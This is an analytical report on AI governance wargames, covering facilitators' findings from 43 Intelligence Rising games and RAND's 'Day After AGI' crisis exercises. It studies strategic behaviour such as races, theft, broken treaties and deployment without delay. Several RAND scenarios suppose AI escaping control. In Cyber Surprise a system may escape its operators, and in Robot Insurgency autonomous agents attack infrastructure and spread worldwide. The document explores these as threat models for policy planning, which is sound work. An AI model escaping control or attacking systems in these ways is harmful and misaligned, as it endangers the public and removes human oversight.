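In 2023, the designers added a "policy tree", which Gruetzemacher and colleagues say reflects progress and consolidation in research on governing frontier AI, the most advanced models of the day. The name suggests that policies build on one another as technologies do. That would help government players, who often struggled to think of inventive regulations, but it would also give the designers more control over what governments can do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games that used the policy tree from their analysis, so their findings describe the older rules. At one participant's request, the team also separated compute, the hardware and processing capacity used to train and run AI, from the talent score and gave it its own mechanism.

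CSER now counts five versions of the game: an online role-play, a tabletop role-play, an educational board game, a free-form exercise for large groups, and another for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers. The last two return to the loose format of 2017, presumably because detailed rules are hard to use with 60 players or with busy officials. A standard session has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours. Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that a shortened game takes about three hours and that attempts to shorten it further had failed. CSER surveys participants before and after sessions to measure the effect on them.

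The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay, founded in 2022, now runs the game. The individual contributors transferred their rights in the game to the charity in 2024. *Science 2030* (Brammer, Vora and colleagues), an article by staff of Google DeepMind and the charity, puts the number of participants at more than 250. The 43 games up to July 2024 usually had 8 to 12 participants each, which probably adds up to more than 250, so the figure may cover only part of the game's history.

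The article introduces a newer game, also called Science 2030, which the two organisations designed together to explore how AI may affect science and society. It is about friction between policymakers, funders, university researchers and company labs, who have different incentives and timelines, rather than a race between states. The charity presented it at the SXSW festival in London in June 2026 with Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) describes it as a way to "windtunnel" the next five years of AI for science.

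## What facilitators recorded across 43 games of Intelligence Rising

The main published account of what happens over many real games of Intelligence Rising is a 2025 paper in the journal *Futures* by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. It pools facilitators' recollections of 43 games, almost 200 hours of play. Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher facilitated those games, sometimes together, and all three had helped to create Intelligence Rising. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who did not facilitate, led the effort to collect and combine the others' recollections.

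### How the facilitators pooled their recollections

The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, giving the date, the place, the group, any changes to the format and the main events in the early, middle, late and final stages. Facilitators also ranked how strongly eleven themes had featured, including agreements between states or companies, military threats, espionage and competition for researchers. They completed forms for 17 of the 43 games and wrote client reports for about a quarter of the games. At least 15 or so games had neither document, and for those the study relies on memory alone.

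Before the study, Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from that person's own games. Working alone, each facilitator then answered three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views. In a joint session, they put the answers on virtual sticky notes, grouped them and named the groups. The second question produced twelve clusters. A table in the paper links most of the patterns in these clusters to the relevant game rules, which makes it easier to see the designers' influence on them.

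Listing their answers separately kept the facilitators from simply agreeing with whoever spoke first. But they had been sharing lessons from their games for years, and they acknowledge that their reflections are not independent of one another and that, as designers, they pushed stories in particular directions, both knowingly and unknowingly. CSER lists making RTAI and its risks feel more plausible as the game's first function, so a good facilitator will produce some alarming stories.

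The paper combines online and in-person games because whether a game was online did not seem to affect its story directly. But the facilitators found online games harder to follow, since players talked in parallel video chats and private messages. A facilitator who missed some of the negotiations may remember an attack better than the offer that might have prevented it. Gruetzemacher also told Axios that online players tended to lose interest or work on their emails.

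### Cyber theft of research

Governments did most of the spying, though companies did it too. Early in a game, teams used cyber power to copy a rival's research or sabotage it. Some used older methods, such as bribing employees of a foreign lab. Teams gained more cyber power later, partly by developing AI systems that could find software weaknesses automatically. Late thefts were often decisive. Occasionally a team gained such a large cyber advantage that it won before anyone developed radically transformative AI (RTAI).

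In the last turns, one side often led in cyber power while the other led in AI research, which surprised the facilitators. A company and its government could use an action to combine their cyber defences, but the attacker might still win the dice roll. Under the simplified rule in the invented turn above, China's six points of cyber power have a 54% chance of beating Alphabet's four. If the United States adds its four points to the defence, the chance falls to 25%. If China can try twice, its chance of succeeding at least once is 44%.

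A theft in the final turn could disrupt the game, because the facilitator resolved all the moves together and the victim had little time to respond. The two sides sometimes escalated to further attacks or started negotiating. In other games nobody reacted, and both sides then rolled dice to see whether their systems were safe.

The rules make theft attractive because a team can attack in secret and gain a finished technology. In reality, a thief would also need the hardware and staff to use what it stole. But the players themselves chose to attack often, and they defended poorly. Teams that had played well for hours often discovered near the end that they had failed to secure their systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that such failures are among the most likely causes of a war late in an AI race. The games support the more modest claim that people busy competing on research tend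 to neglect security, even when the rules make theft easy.

Facilitators also noticed that a build-up of cyber power could be more destabilising than a build-up of military force. They attribute this to secrecy, since teams build up military force in public but can often build up cyber power in secret, and to players' sense that using cyber power broke fewer norms. Both explanations are plausible, but the first reflects the game's secrecy rule as much as the real world.

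### Blocs and races

Players usually divided into an American bloc and a Chinese one. The Chinese government and Tencent or Baidu effectively acted as one team. Their players spent most turns planning at the same table, although the facilitators presented them as separate and never told them to cooperate. The American government had to work harder for cooperation, and often spent the early turns trying to persuade an American company to join a common strategy. By the middle of the game, teams were setting up joint organisations, such as an industry body for AI safety or a public-private partnership to develop more advanced AI.

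The choice of teams made national blocs likely. There were two teams from each country and no others, so each team's obvious partner was the other team from its own country. A European government or a chip manufacturer might have had reasons to deal with both sides. The players chose to have the Chinese teams work closely together, though this may reflect what mostly Western players believe about China more than how Chinese companies behave.

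When teams made all their research public, the companies almost always began to race. They recruited each other's researchers and favoured projects that would increase their own research capacity. In most games, governments then raced through their companies by funding them, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. In a large minority of games, the governments competed directly, often by nationalising companies because they were better at research. When neither government did much, American companies tended to reach RTAI ahead of Chinese ones, but they often neglected safety and sometimes provoked a violent response from China.

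The companies spent a lot of time telling governments, including the rival one, how important AI safety was. Yet those that wanted to be first put most of their research into more powerful AI, openly or in secret. As they neared RTAI, they rushed to do the missing safety work or tried to get governments to pay for it. This is rational under the rules, which reward other research immediately and safety research only near the end. If the game rewarded early safety work, perhaps through customers who demanded it, companies might be less hypocritical.

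Often several teams deployed RTAI on the last turn. Sometimes a team had published the necessary breakthrough, and sometimes the facilitator used an inject to announce that outsiders had discovered it independently, which helped more teams deploy RTAI.

### Runner-up teams that attack the leader

In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying RTAI. This side was usually a bloc, such as China and Tencent, that had learned from public research or spying that Alphabet was close. It might try to halt the project with a cyberattack, steal the technology or use military force. In a few games, somebody used nuclear weapons. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, military conflict never improved a game's outcome. It destroyed data centres and safety research, reduced the supply of AI talent and gave the survivors a reason to rush deployment.

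The victory rules largely explain these attacks. A runner-up that cares only about winning gets nothing whether or not the leader's system is safe, so even an attack with a one in ten chance of success is worth trying. The game also ends soon afterwards, so the attacker doesn't face the consequences.

In the payoff matrices of RAND's 2025 model, discussed earlier, the country that comes second receives its own payoff, *B*, which can be large. Intelligence Rising has no score for second place, so players have to imagine life under a rival's RTAI, and many imagined something terrible. Teams that had worked hard on safety still saw the game end badly because a state that was behind started a conflict to keep a rival's values from becoming permanent.

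The facilitators came to believe that good outcomes often require an agreement that whoever wins the race will let other governments survive. In terms of the matrix, the agreement would raise *B*. They acknowledge that a winner could break its word once nobody was strong enough to object, and that states with territorial claims, such as Russia's in Ukraine or China's on Taiwan, may not want to promise to leave others alone. The argument for the agreement rests on why runners-up attacked rather than how often they did, and a real government might have the same reason even without a rule that makes second place worthless.

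Running the games also made the facilitators much more worried that an AI race could cause a direct military conflict. They are committed to Western values, but they became more willing to accept a Chinese win that left Western states their autonomy, because they consider a global catastrophe far worse.

### Hurried talks and broken treaties

Players who portrayed American or Chinese leaders more realistically often ended up negotiating in the last turns. These talks usually failed to produce terms that suited both states. When teams did draft an agreement quickly, one of them often broke it, and the game ended with cyberattacks or fighting. The teams also disagreed about how much safety research existed, because some had kept theirs private and others had not paid attention to what was public.

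Players were partly to blame for the haste because they could have started talking earlier, but they also had about half an hour for two years of diplomacy. Real leaders would have more time to exchange drafts and send inspectors, although a sudden breakthrough might leave them with much less than two years. The observation that late talks fail comes from games in which people had minutes to negotiate, so diplomats may do better.

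Treaties to slow RTAI or develop it jointly were rare. The paper's abstract lists the emergence of international agreements as a recurring theme, probably meaning agreements of all kinds, but its table mentions only "the few games" with an agreement about RTAI. Most of those games had at least one defection, typically by a team with a lot of AI research capacity. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty that bans more advanced AI until the safety research is complete, then secretly continues developing it.

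When several parties sign a treaty, at least one defection can be likely even if each party usually complies. If four parties each had a 30% chance of cheating and decided independently, at least one would cheat in 76% of games. The pattern suggests that a treaty that fails after one defection is fragile, even when most of its signatories are honest, but it does not show that governments and companies usually break AI treaties.

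The optional treaty check also encourages cheating. The facilitator secretly asks players whether they will comply, which makes even those who had not thought of defecting consider it, and the game has no shared victory to reward compliance. Players still chose to defect, since they could have answered that they would comply. Running the same game with a shared victory would test how much the rules contributed.

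The facilitators saw the best prospects in games where players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict verification for companies as well as states.

### Taiwan's chip plants

Taiwan came up often because it makes most of the chips that advanced AI needs. In around a third of the most recent games, compute was China's main reason for acting against Taiwan, and the Chinese military invaded and seized the plants of the chipmaker TSMC. In other games, China blockaded the island or disrupted its chip exports. American companies then lost much of their supply, while China sometimes gained computing power by restarting the plants.

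Gruetzemacher and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Taiwan usually doesn't determine who wins, and that attacks on the supply chain slow AI progress without stopping it. This conclusion depends heavily on the facilitators, who decide how much research capacity a blockade removes, how long a damaged plant stays shut and how many chips come from elsewhere. They had assumed TSMC's new Arizona plants would be running by 2026 or 2027. When they wrote the paper, they expected a delay until 2028, and they noted that a real disruption could be worse than the games suggested. If the facilitators had ruled that American labs lost nearly all their new chips for two turns, the same invasion might have decided the game.

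The players' choices are more informative here. The rules don't require a Chinese player to attack Taiwan, and an attack uses one of China's two policy actions per turn, but many players decided that the chips were worth it. "Most recent" is vague. If it means the 15 games from January 2023 onwards, a third would be about five invasions.

### Deployment without delay, and earlier pauses

No team in the 43 games chose to delay deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost all games. Some of the players who turned it down had spent the session arguing for AI safety in character, and many came from backgrounds where people take the risk seriously. The absence of any such delay is the study's most striking finding and one of the easiest to trust as a record of what happened. Facilitators might misremember how many treaties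 collapsed, but at least one of the three would probably remember a team that stopped at the last minute.

Suppose that a team's system has a 70% chance of being safe now and a 90% chance after another turn of safety research. If the team cares only about winning, it should wait only if a rival has less than about a 22% chance of deploying first, because 78% of 90% is roughly 70%. With several teams close to RTAI, few players would be confident that the chance was that low. A team that cares only about avoiding catastrophe should always wait, provided that its rival's system is at least as safe as its own is now. So players who deployed instead of waiting either put winning first or believed that their rivals were more dangerous than themselves.

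The format may have added to the pressure. The offer came near the end of a four- or five-hour session, when people want to find out how the story ends, and players risked no real lives by choosing not to delay. If 40 teams had faced the choice independently and none had delayed, one could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 7% of such teams would delay. That figure would apply only to similar players under the same rules, and the paper does not give the number of teams that received the offer.

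Facilitators also reported that pausing AI development before anyone reached RTAI frequently led to better outcomes and often prevented catastrophe, though they called such caution "perhaps less realistic". These pauses came earlier than the decisions covered by the finding about delay, which concerns teams that already had RTAI within reach and had to decide whether to switch it on. During a pause, players stopped developing more advanced AI so that safety research could catch up. A team could therefore deploy RTAI without further delay after a successful pause of several years, because it considered its system safe enough.

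"Often" here must refer to the games in which somebody paused. The paper doesn't report how many there were, and treaties to slow RTAI were rare. A pause also improves the ending almost by construction, because it gives teams time to develop safety technologies, which can lead the facilitator to offer better odds on the safety roll, and it may reduce the number of teams that roll. A good ending is much more likely when one team rolls with a 90% chance of success after a pause than when three teams each roll at 80%. The benefit of a pause is therefore largely built into the game, but the failure to arrange one in most games was the players' own doing.

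### American elections

The American players were often preoccupied with elections. In the turn before one, they sometimes used all their actions to help the president or the party win again, which left none for AI policy. AI decided the vote in only a few games, and only near the end.

A change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually very disruptive. The American team often abandoned its previous strategy in the next turn, other states could no longer rely on its agreements, and these games tended to end badly. In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to the White House, Gruetzemacher told Axios that AI races are "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States" and that he was seeing exactly this at the time. He also said safety could sometimes remain a priority if the American team treated it as part of national security.

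The game's rules set the timing of elections and much of the risk that the governing party will change. Players can influence the odds, but a roll still decides each election. If each election had an even chance of changing the party in power, 75% of games would have at least one change in the first two elections, however well the players governed.

What happened after a change of president was closer to a result produced by the players, but it depended heavily on their acting. The facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. A player who has just spent an hour building a treaty may tear it up to show that the new president is different. The effects varied with how players portrayed the new Republican president. The paper interprets this variation as a sign of how uncertain the real consequences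 would be, but it may equally reflect how little the players knew about the role.

The paper doesn't describe what happened when a Democrat succeeded a Republican president. Most of the games took place while Joe Biden was in office, so the first change of party would normally have brought in a Republican. The games therefore cannot separate the effect of a particular party taking office from the effect of any change of party.

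By comparison, China seemed consistent and often more responsible. Its players did safety research or had Tencent do it, and they raised safety with American companies. The game's design explains most of the consistency, since only the American team faces elections. The interest in safety was the players' choice, but the facilitators also found that players, who were mainly American and European, were less comfortable portraying Chinese actors than Western ones.

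### Companies that act behind Washington's back

American companies deceived their government much more often than Chinese companies deceived theirs. They made commitments in public and broke them in private, often to speed up their research. Audits could have exposed this, but government players rarely gave them priority. Companies usually wanted something in return for cooperating with the government, such as lighter regulation. For example, the American government often asked companies to develop autonomous weapons. Some refused, but in quite a few games companies agreed in exchange for resources.

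Late in the game, an American company's research capacity and ready cash could match what the government was able to spend on AI. When the two formed a partnership, the company often kept the decision to deploy RTAI, and the government's role was to defend the company, with military force if necessary. The government very rarely used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets federal agencies direct companies when national security requires it.

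The rules allow companies in both countries to act secretly, so they don't explain the difference on their own. They do give American companies more bargaining power, because Beijing is likely to nationalise a company that defies it, while Washington would face a fight it might lose. Most of the remaining difference came from how players saw the two countries, since the Tencent players had often spent the game planning with their government and had little to hide. The rules therefore explain part of the result, but they don't explain why players neglected audits, because any government team could have proposed one with an ordinary policy action.

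### Slow policy and nationalisation

In most games, governments reacted to harms from the previous generation of AI while companies worked on the next one. Some government players were still working on misinformation, data governance or autonomous weapons when companies were already pursuing large-scale job automation or RTAI. Others acted strongly on AI safety early in the game and then turned to other goals, which makes Gruetzemacher and colleagues wonder whether governments' attention to AI after ChatGPT would last. Global stability could fall from seven to two or three by the fourth turn.

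The general pattern is largely built into the game, because the design favours fast companies over slow governments. The fall in stability is largely built in too, because a government has only two policy actions per turn to deal with new harms and everything else. The evidence about the players comes from how they used those actions. They concentrated on national advantage or on harms that had already appeared, and they rarely considered that early choices would limit later ones. A more inventive team could have done better under the same rules.

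Near the end of a game, governments that had fallen behind often tried to take control of companies. China nationalised its companies with little trouble, sometimes gaining a decisive advantage in cyber power. Full nationalisation was less common in the United States, where attempts typically came late and often ended in a public-private partnership. The facilitators believe that nationalisation, especially when international agreements support it, gives players the best chance of building RTAI safely, because fewer parties have to coordinate.

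China's advantage in nationalisation comes almost entirely from the rules, which put extra checks only on American attempts. The paper recommends that governments study nationalisation early so that they don't have to improvise it. The games give some support to the concern about improvising, since players left nationalisation until late and struggled with it. The claim that nationalisation would make AI safer rests more on reasoning about coordination than on the games.

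### Frequencies and causes

The study seldom counts anything. Its wording for how often some of these events occurred runs as follows:

| Event | Frequency according to the paper |
|---|---|
| A team steals model weights or algorithmic secrets | One of the most common things in all games |
| At least one team champions AI safety | Almost every game |
| States race through companies | Most games |
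| States race directly | A large minority of games |
| The runner-up attacks the leader | Quite a few games |
| Teams agree to slow RTAI or develop it jointly | Few games |
| Chips are the main reason for China's action against Taiwan | Around a third of the most recent games |
| A team delays RTAI over imminent safety concerns | No games |

The paper gives a fraction only for Taiwan, and its denominator is unclear. The facilitators ranked eleven themes on each of the 17 forms, so the paper could have included a tally for those games, but it doesn't. A tally would still have been imprecise. If ten of the 17 games had contained an attack on the leader, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 78%, even if the games were a random sample. The sample probably wasn't random, since facilitators may have been more likely to write up games that interested them.

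Even with more careful counting, facilitators would learn only how often events happen in Intelligence Rising. The designers made AI progress fast, wrote the victory conditions and chose who could play, which all affect how often teams race or attack. The game's frequencies therefore don't give a government the probability of a real Chinese attack on an American lab.

The 43 games are much better evidence of what is possible than of what is likely. When a company signs a treaty and keeps working in secret, one game is enough to show that a treaty binding only governments would have a gap. If this happens with many different groups, it is less likely to be one player's eccentric idea, and treaty drafters have good reason to plan for it. Players also found combinations of events that a short list of risks might omit, such as a theft during final negotiations or a safety agreement that fails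 because the losing side fears for its survival.

Causes are harder to establish, because the facilitators never set out to change one rule while keeping the others fixed. They report that good outcomes almost always required coordination. But coordinated teams also do more safety work, face fewer rival deployments and may get better odds from a facilitator who approves of their actions. Players who cooperate readily may also be more cautious in other ways. A fairer test of elections, for example, would randomly assign similar groups to games with and without them and have the same facilitators run both. Such a test would be an alternative conditions game, one of Bartels's four types, and Intelligence Rising was not designed as one.

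"Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics" calls for other teams to develop and run role-plays about AI, so that researchers can compare lessons from facilitators with different assumptions.

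## RAND's simulated White House meetings on AI crises

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI runs two-hour exercises that each cover roughly one week, whereas Intelligence Rising covers ten years or more of rivalry in an afternoon. RAND's players form a single American committee that must advise the president during an AI crisis, and nobody wins or loses. RAND runs these "Day After AGI" exercises on its Infinite Potential platform. Since all the players represent the same government, the exercises are mostly about disagreements among its officials over what is happening, what to do and who has the power to do it.

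### Two hours, one committee

RAND used this method long before applying it to AI. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, it used "The Day After" exercises to study nuclear proliferation before adapting them to attacks on information systems. The later sessions took senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry through a fictional regional crisis.

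In the AI version, 10 to 16 players usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in emergencies. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Each player represents a department, such as State or the Treasury, but may depart from the department's usual position and doesn't have to imitate any real secretary. An expert briefs the group on the crisis and answers questions. The players then discuss what the crisis means, consider courses of action prepared by their fictional staffs, and work out what to recommend to the president.

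In the second turn, the players get new information, which usually makes the crisis worse but sometimes just sends it in an unexpected direction. At the end, the facilitator asks them what they now think of their earlier advice. Some groups also "backcast", or ask what somebody could have done beforehand to prevent or soften the crisis.

The organisers set the scenario 12 to 18 months ahead and tell players to assume that politics, diplomacy and technical vulnerabilities are otherwise much as they are today. Players need no preparation, so busy officials can attend and RAND can repeat a scenario with many different groups. The format limits how deep the discussion can go. If 14 people share two hours, each has less than nine minutes to speak, and briefings reduce that further.

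In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) expect the effects of AGI to be too large and uncertain for Washington to deal with mainly in advance. Policy will probably develop through incidents that demand a response, so RAND simulates crises rather than, say, the drafting of a law. The organisers want to learn which questions players had to settle before choosing a response, which capabilities they wished the government had, and which playbooks (response plans written before a crisis) they found missing. Notetakers listen for all three, including needs that players imply without stating, and RAND analysts who watched the session review the notes afterwards.

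### How many runs

The earliest sessions in RAND's published reports date from the spring of 2025. By October of that year, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which comes to about 13 players per run. By June 2026, RAND was claiming "hundreds" of simulations. The published reports cover fewer:

| Subject of the report | Runs | When |
|---|---|---|
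| Two Moonshots | 6 | Published October 2025 |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Two months from spring 2025 |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | 2025 |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Published April 2026 |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 |
| Loss of control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 |
| Economic and societal impacts | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 |
| European games | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 |

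These add up to 102, but some runs are probably counted twice. For example, the loss-of-control report includes Cyber Surprise games and shares a scenario called Business and Civil Society with the report on economic effects. If "hundreds" means at least 200, these eight reports cover about half of the sessions at most.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the scenario. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims that its own system has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks for the government's direct support. In Girven's shorter account, China announces its project, which would be a different problem for the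 committee because a government may announce an ambitious target to impress its rivals but has less reason to fake a secret decision.

Players first had to decide whether to believe either claim. One came from intelligence reports about a rival's schedule, and the other from a company that had an interest in being believed because it wanted help. The players concluded that the government needed its own ways to understand the most advanced AI, at home and abroad, and a framework for working with the companies that build it.

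They then debated what was holding American companies back. Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some saw a chance to give the companies proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Players also considered more drastic options. Some recommended acting against China's AI programme, while others were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

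Players' choice between the drastic options depended on whether they thought being first to AGI would bring a lasting advantage, and on how they weighed AI's danger to humanity against the danger of falling behind. Players who expected a lasting advantage were more willing to consider measures that would help American AI but might make a crisis with China more likely or harder to contain. Players who played down the danger to humanity wanted to speed up the American effort or slow down the Chinese one, while those who emphasised it sought an understanding with China.

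These quantities also appear in RAND's payoff model from the same year, where *A* − *B* is the advantage of being first, *c* is the shared cost of acceleration, and both countries agree on the values. In Two Moonshots, people on the same side disagreed about both. With the example numbers used earlier, an official who puts *c* at 1 sees a prisoner's dilemma and recommends acceleration, while a colleague who puts it at 3 sees a stag hunt and recommends talks. Both reason correctly from their own numbers, so the American move depends on whose estimate the president accepts.

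Players also disagreed about how much time they had, because they defined AGI differently. Someone who means a system that can do every intellectual task a person can might expect years of adjustment, while someone who means a system that quickly improves beyond human ability might expect weeks. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a response so aggressive that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures to carry it out.

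The designers chose the 12-month deadline and the company's breakthrough, so urgency was built into the scenario. The players decided how to respond. They first demanded better information, but some of their proposals would have cut short the process for checking it.

### Cyber Surprise

At the start of Cyber Surprise, American intelligence learns that China has developed LING MAO, an AI system that automates software work such as analysing and writing code and fixing its vulnerabilities. As LING MAO comes online, American spies lose the access they have had to Chinese networks for years, because the system fixes the vulnerabilities they relied on.

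Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Taiwan suffers crippling disruption just before a major typhoon that threatens its chip production. The evidence points towards Beijing but is inconclusive. The Chinese state may have launched the attacks, LING MAO may have escaped its operators' control, or a third party may be taking advantage of the confusion.

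According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report, six sessions in 2025 included RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials. Many participants argued for aggressive countermeasures, such as sabotaging LING MAO or exploiting the remaining access before it vanished, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power and thought this could justify risking retaliation.

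The options compete with one another, since sabotage tends to reveal the foothold it relies on, which ends any spying through it. The article gives much more space to players who wanted to escalate than to those who resisted, so the strength of the opposition is hard to judge. The players didn't know who was behind the attacks, how capable LING MAO was, or how far comparable American models had progressed.

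China's first act in the scenario is defensive. It repairs its own software, but each repair removes some of Washington's footholds there, and the players treated the repairs as a threat. International relations theorists call this a security dilemma, in which one state makes itself safer and thereby makes another feel less safe. The designers also built in pressure to act quickly, because the footholds keep disappearing. If 10% of the remaining footholds disappeared each day, a committee that waited a week for firmer evidence would have fewer than half of them left. Nobody played China, so the players who chose to strike never had to deal with a Chinese reply.

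### Robot Insurgency

The Robot Insurgency scenario opens with a large cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that run water and power supplies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. When the committee meets again, a week later in the story, it learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They have no known motive and don't communicate.

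RAND ran this scenario four times, with 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including seven who had been "principals", or senior decision-makers. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth session had worked in government, but nine of the 12 in the third were junior analysts. RAND first invited officials whose offices dealt with AI, then people from other national security agencies, people whom invitees recommended, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. A group recruited this way probably takes the subject more seriously than a real committee would.

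In every session, players asked whether China was involved, and their preferred response changed completely with the answer:

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly around the world | Essential partner |

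Players considered these responses incompatible, since the United States can't easily mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it to help contain an AI agent. A committee that is 60% sure of China's guilt and acts on it has a 40% chance of attacking an innocent country whose help it may need.

Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They also wanted to shut down vulnerable machines, but all four groups doubted the government could do this on a large scale. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to reach the companies that ran them. Most of the emergency measures would also have had economic side effects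 that nobody present could estimate.

Once they learned that the attacker was an AI, all four groups wanted to strike back but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four wanted a back channel to Beijing, which the two governments would have to set up before such a crisis. In one session, players pointed out that the AI agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks that any international response would use. In every session, at least some players argued that the country would need AI-enabled defences and wanted a plan to keep developing them during the attack.

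In the published account, players disagreed most sharply over whether the government should ask civilians to help, perhaps by destroying machines that could be dangerous. Two groups discussed this. Some players saw it as civil defence, while others thought that vigilantes would smash equipment the country needed and make the crisis worse. Neither group reached a consensus, but both agreed that the government would need a clear message whatever it decided.

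RAND made attribution difficult by withholding the attacker's identity in the first turn, but it did not predetermine how far the players' responses diverged. The organisers could have written a scenario in which the same emergency measures worked against every suspect. In this one, experienced players found that they had to make the main decisions before they knew who was responsible, even though the right choices depended on the attacker's identity.

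### Pandemic, propaganda and loss of control

Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-designed virus, causing a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI merely makes existing biological threats worse or changes them fundamentally. If AI only makes existing threats worse, a government can concentrate on the groups that already want such weapons, but if it lets almost anyone make one, restricting the models becomes more attractive. Players also argued over what should trigger retaliation and how far to restrict science and commerce for security. They gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help against natural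 outbreaks too.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes a threat that is both foreign and domestic. China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger over AI, job losses and safety, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND ran seven games between June 2025 and April 2026 with former federal officials, law students, academics and its own researchers. Players concluded that hostile messages worked because recipients already distrusted the government and AI firms, rather than because the messages were convincing. But nobody played the American public, so this conclusion reflects the players' beliefs about public opinion, not observed reactions. Players also judged that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be too weak for such a fast-moving campaign.

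The RAND report on loss of control draws on 26 games and five scenarios. Two scenarios are about energy, one in Europe and the other on the Korean Peninsula. The other three are Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, and Business and Civil Society. The report treats loss of control broadly, as a period in which a society might lose political legitimacy and economic stability as well as technical control over AI. It sorts preparations by when they matter, from those a government must make beforehand to the decisions that count most once a crisis starts. Pooling five scenarios makes recurring needs easier to spot but harder to interpret, since players in a game about Korean energy supplies and players in one about a runaway system may both ask for "resilience" and mean quite different things.

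RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers another 26 games, in which players from government, business and civil society faced AI-driven economic disruption. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining schemes or unemployment systems could respond. They also noticed that income tax receipts would shrink just as demand for public spending rose. Rivalry with China made these problems harder to solve, because adopting AI faster to keep up could deepen unrest at home, while slowing down could mean losing economic and geopolitical ground.

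### Friction inside the government

Cyber Surprise, Robot Insurgency and Societal Warfare all involve doubt about who the attacker is, but RAND wrote all three. Wargames by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, provide an outside check. These games, which form the sixth part of CSIS's *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, test American responses to destructive cyberattacks. According to the text reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025), players in the China and Russia scenarios held back from quick retaliation because they weren't certain who had attacked. One player described this as having to "hurry up and wait".

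Many players in Cyber Surprise were just as uncertain but wanted to act anyway. The two results are compatible because retaliation requires identifying the attacker, while sabotaging LING MAO would remove a capability that worried Washington whoever had launched the attacks. Slow attribution may therefore delay retaliation without delaying pre-emption, which could easily start the larger conflict.

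Missing intelligence caused trouble even when the attacker's identity was not in question. Players in Two Moonshots couldn't verify China's timetable, and those in Cyber Surprise couldn't assess a Chinese model they had just learned about. The American government in these exercises also knew little about American AI, because the expertise and the most advanced systems were in private companies. In Robot Insurgency, players expected to depend on the owners of the affected networks to learn how the agents were behaving. They weren't sure whether the government should build its own team to analyse AI models or arrange emergency partnerships with the labs. Players in Two Moonshots needed similar help to judge a claim from a lab that wanted money.

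Authority was also unclear, because a committee can recommend shutting down a class of robots, but companies build, sell and operate them, some of them abroad. Two of the Robot Insurgency groups considered requiring shutdown switches in such products and ran into objections about security and civil rights. A switch that lets the government disable a fleet of vehicles is also an attractive target for an attacker. Some players thought the switch would have to be a physical part of the machine, since an attacker who controlled the software could ignore a remote command.

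The Societal Warfare players found gaps between levels of government. State and local officials may be the first to face a campaign that mixes protest, foreign propaganda, hacking and physical attack. They would have to respond without clear communication with federal agencies, and perhaps without understanding the AI systems involved. RAND recommends naming a lead authority for campaigns that cross jurisdictions, which suggests that players couldn't tell who would be in charge. A governor, the FBI and the intelligence agencies could each reasonably think someone else was responsible for handling the same incident.

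Some players in Two Moonshots wanted to skip the normal consultation between departments, which takes time, and the scenario gave them little. But consultation also gives officials a chance to ask whether the intelligence is sound or the company is exaggerating. Players were most inclined to drop these checks when they believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a great advantage, which is when a mistaken response would be especially harmful.

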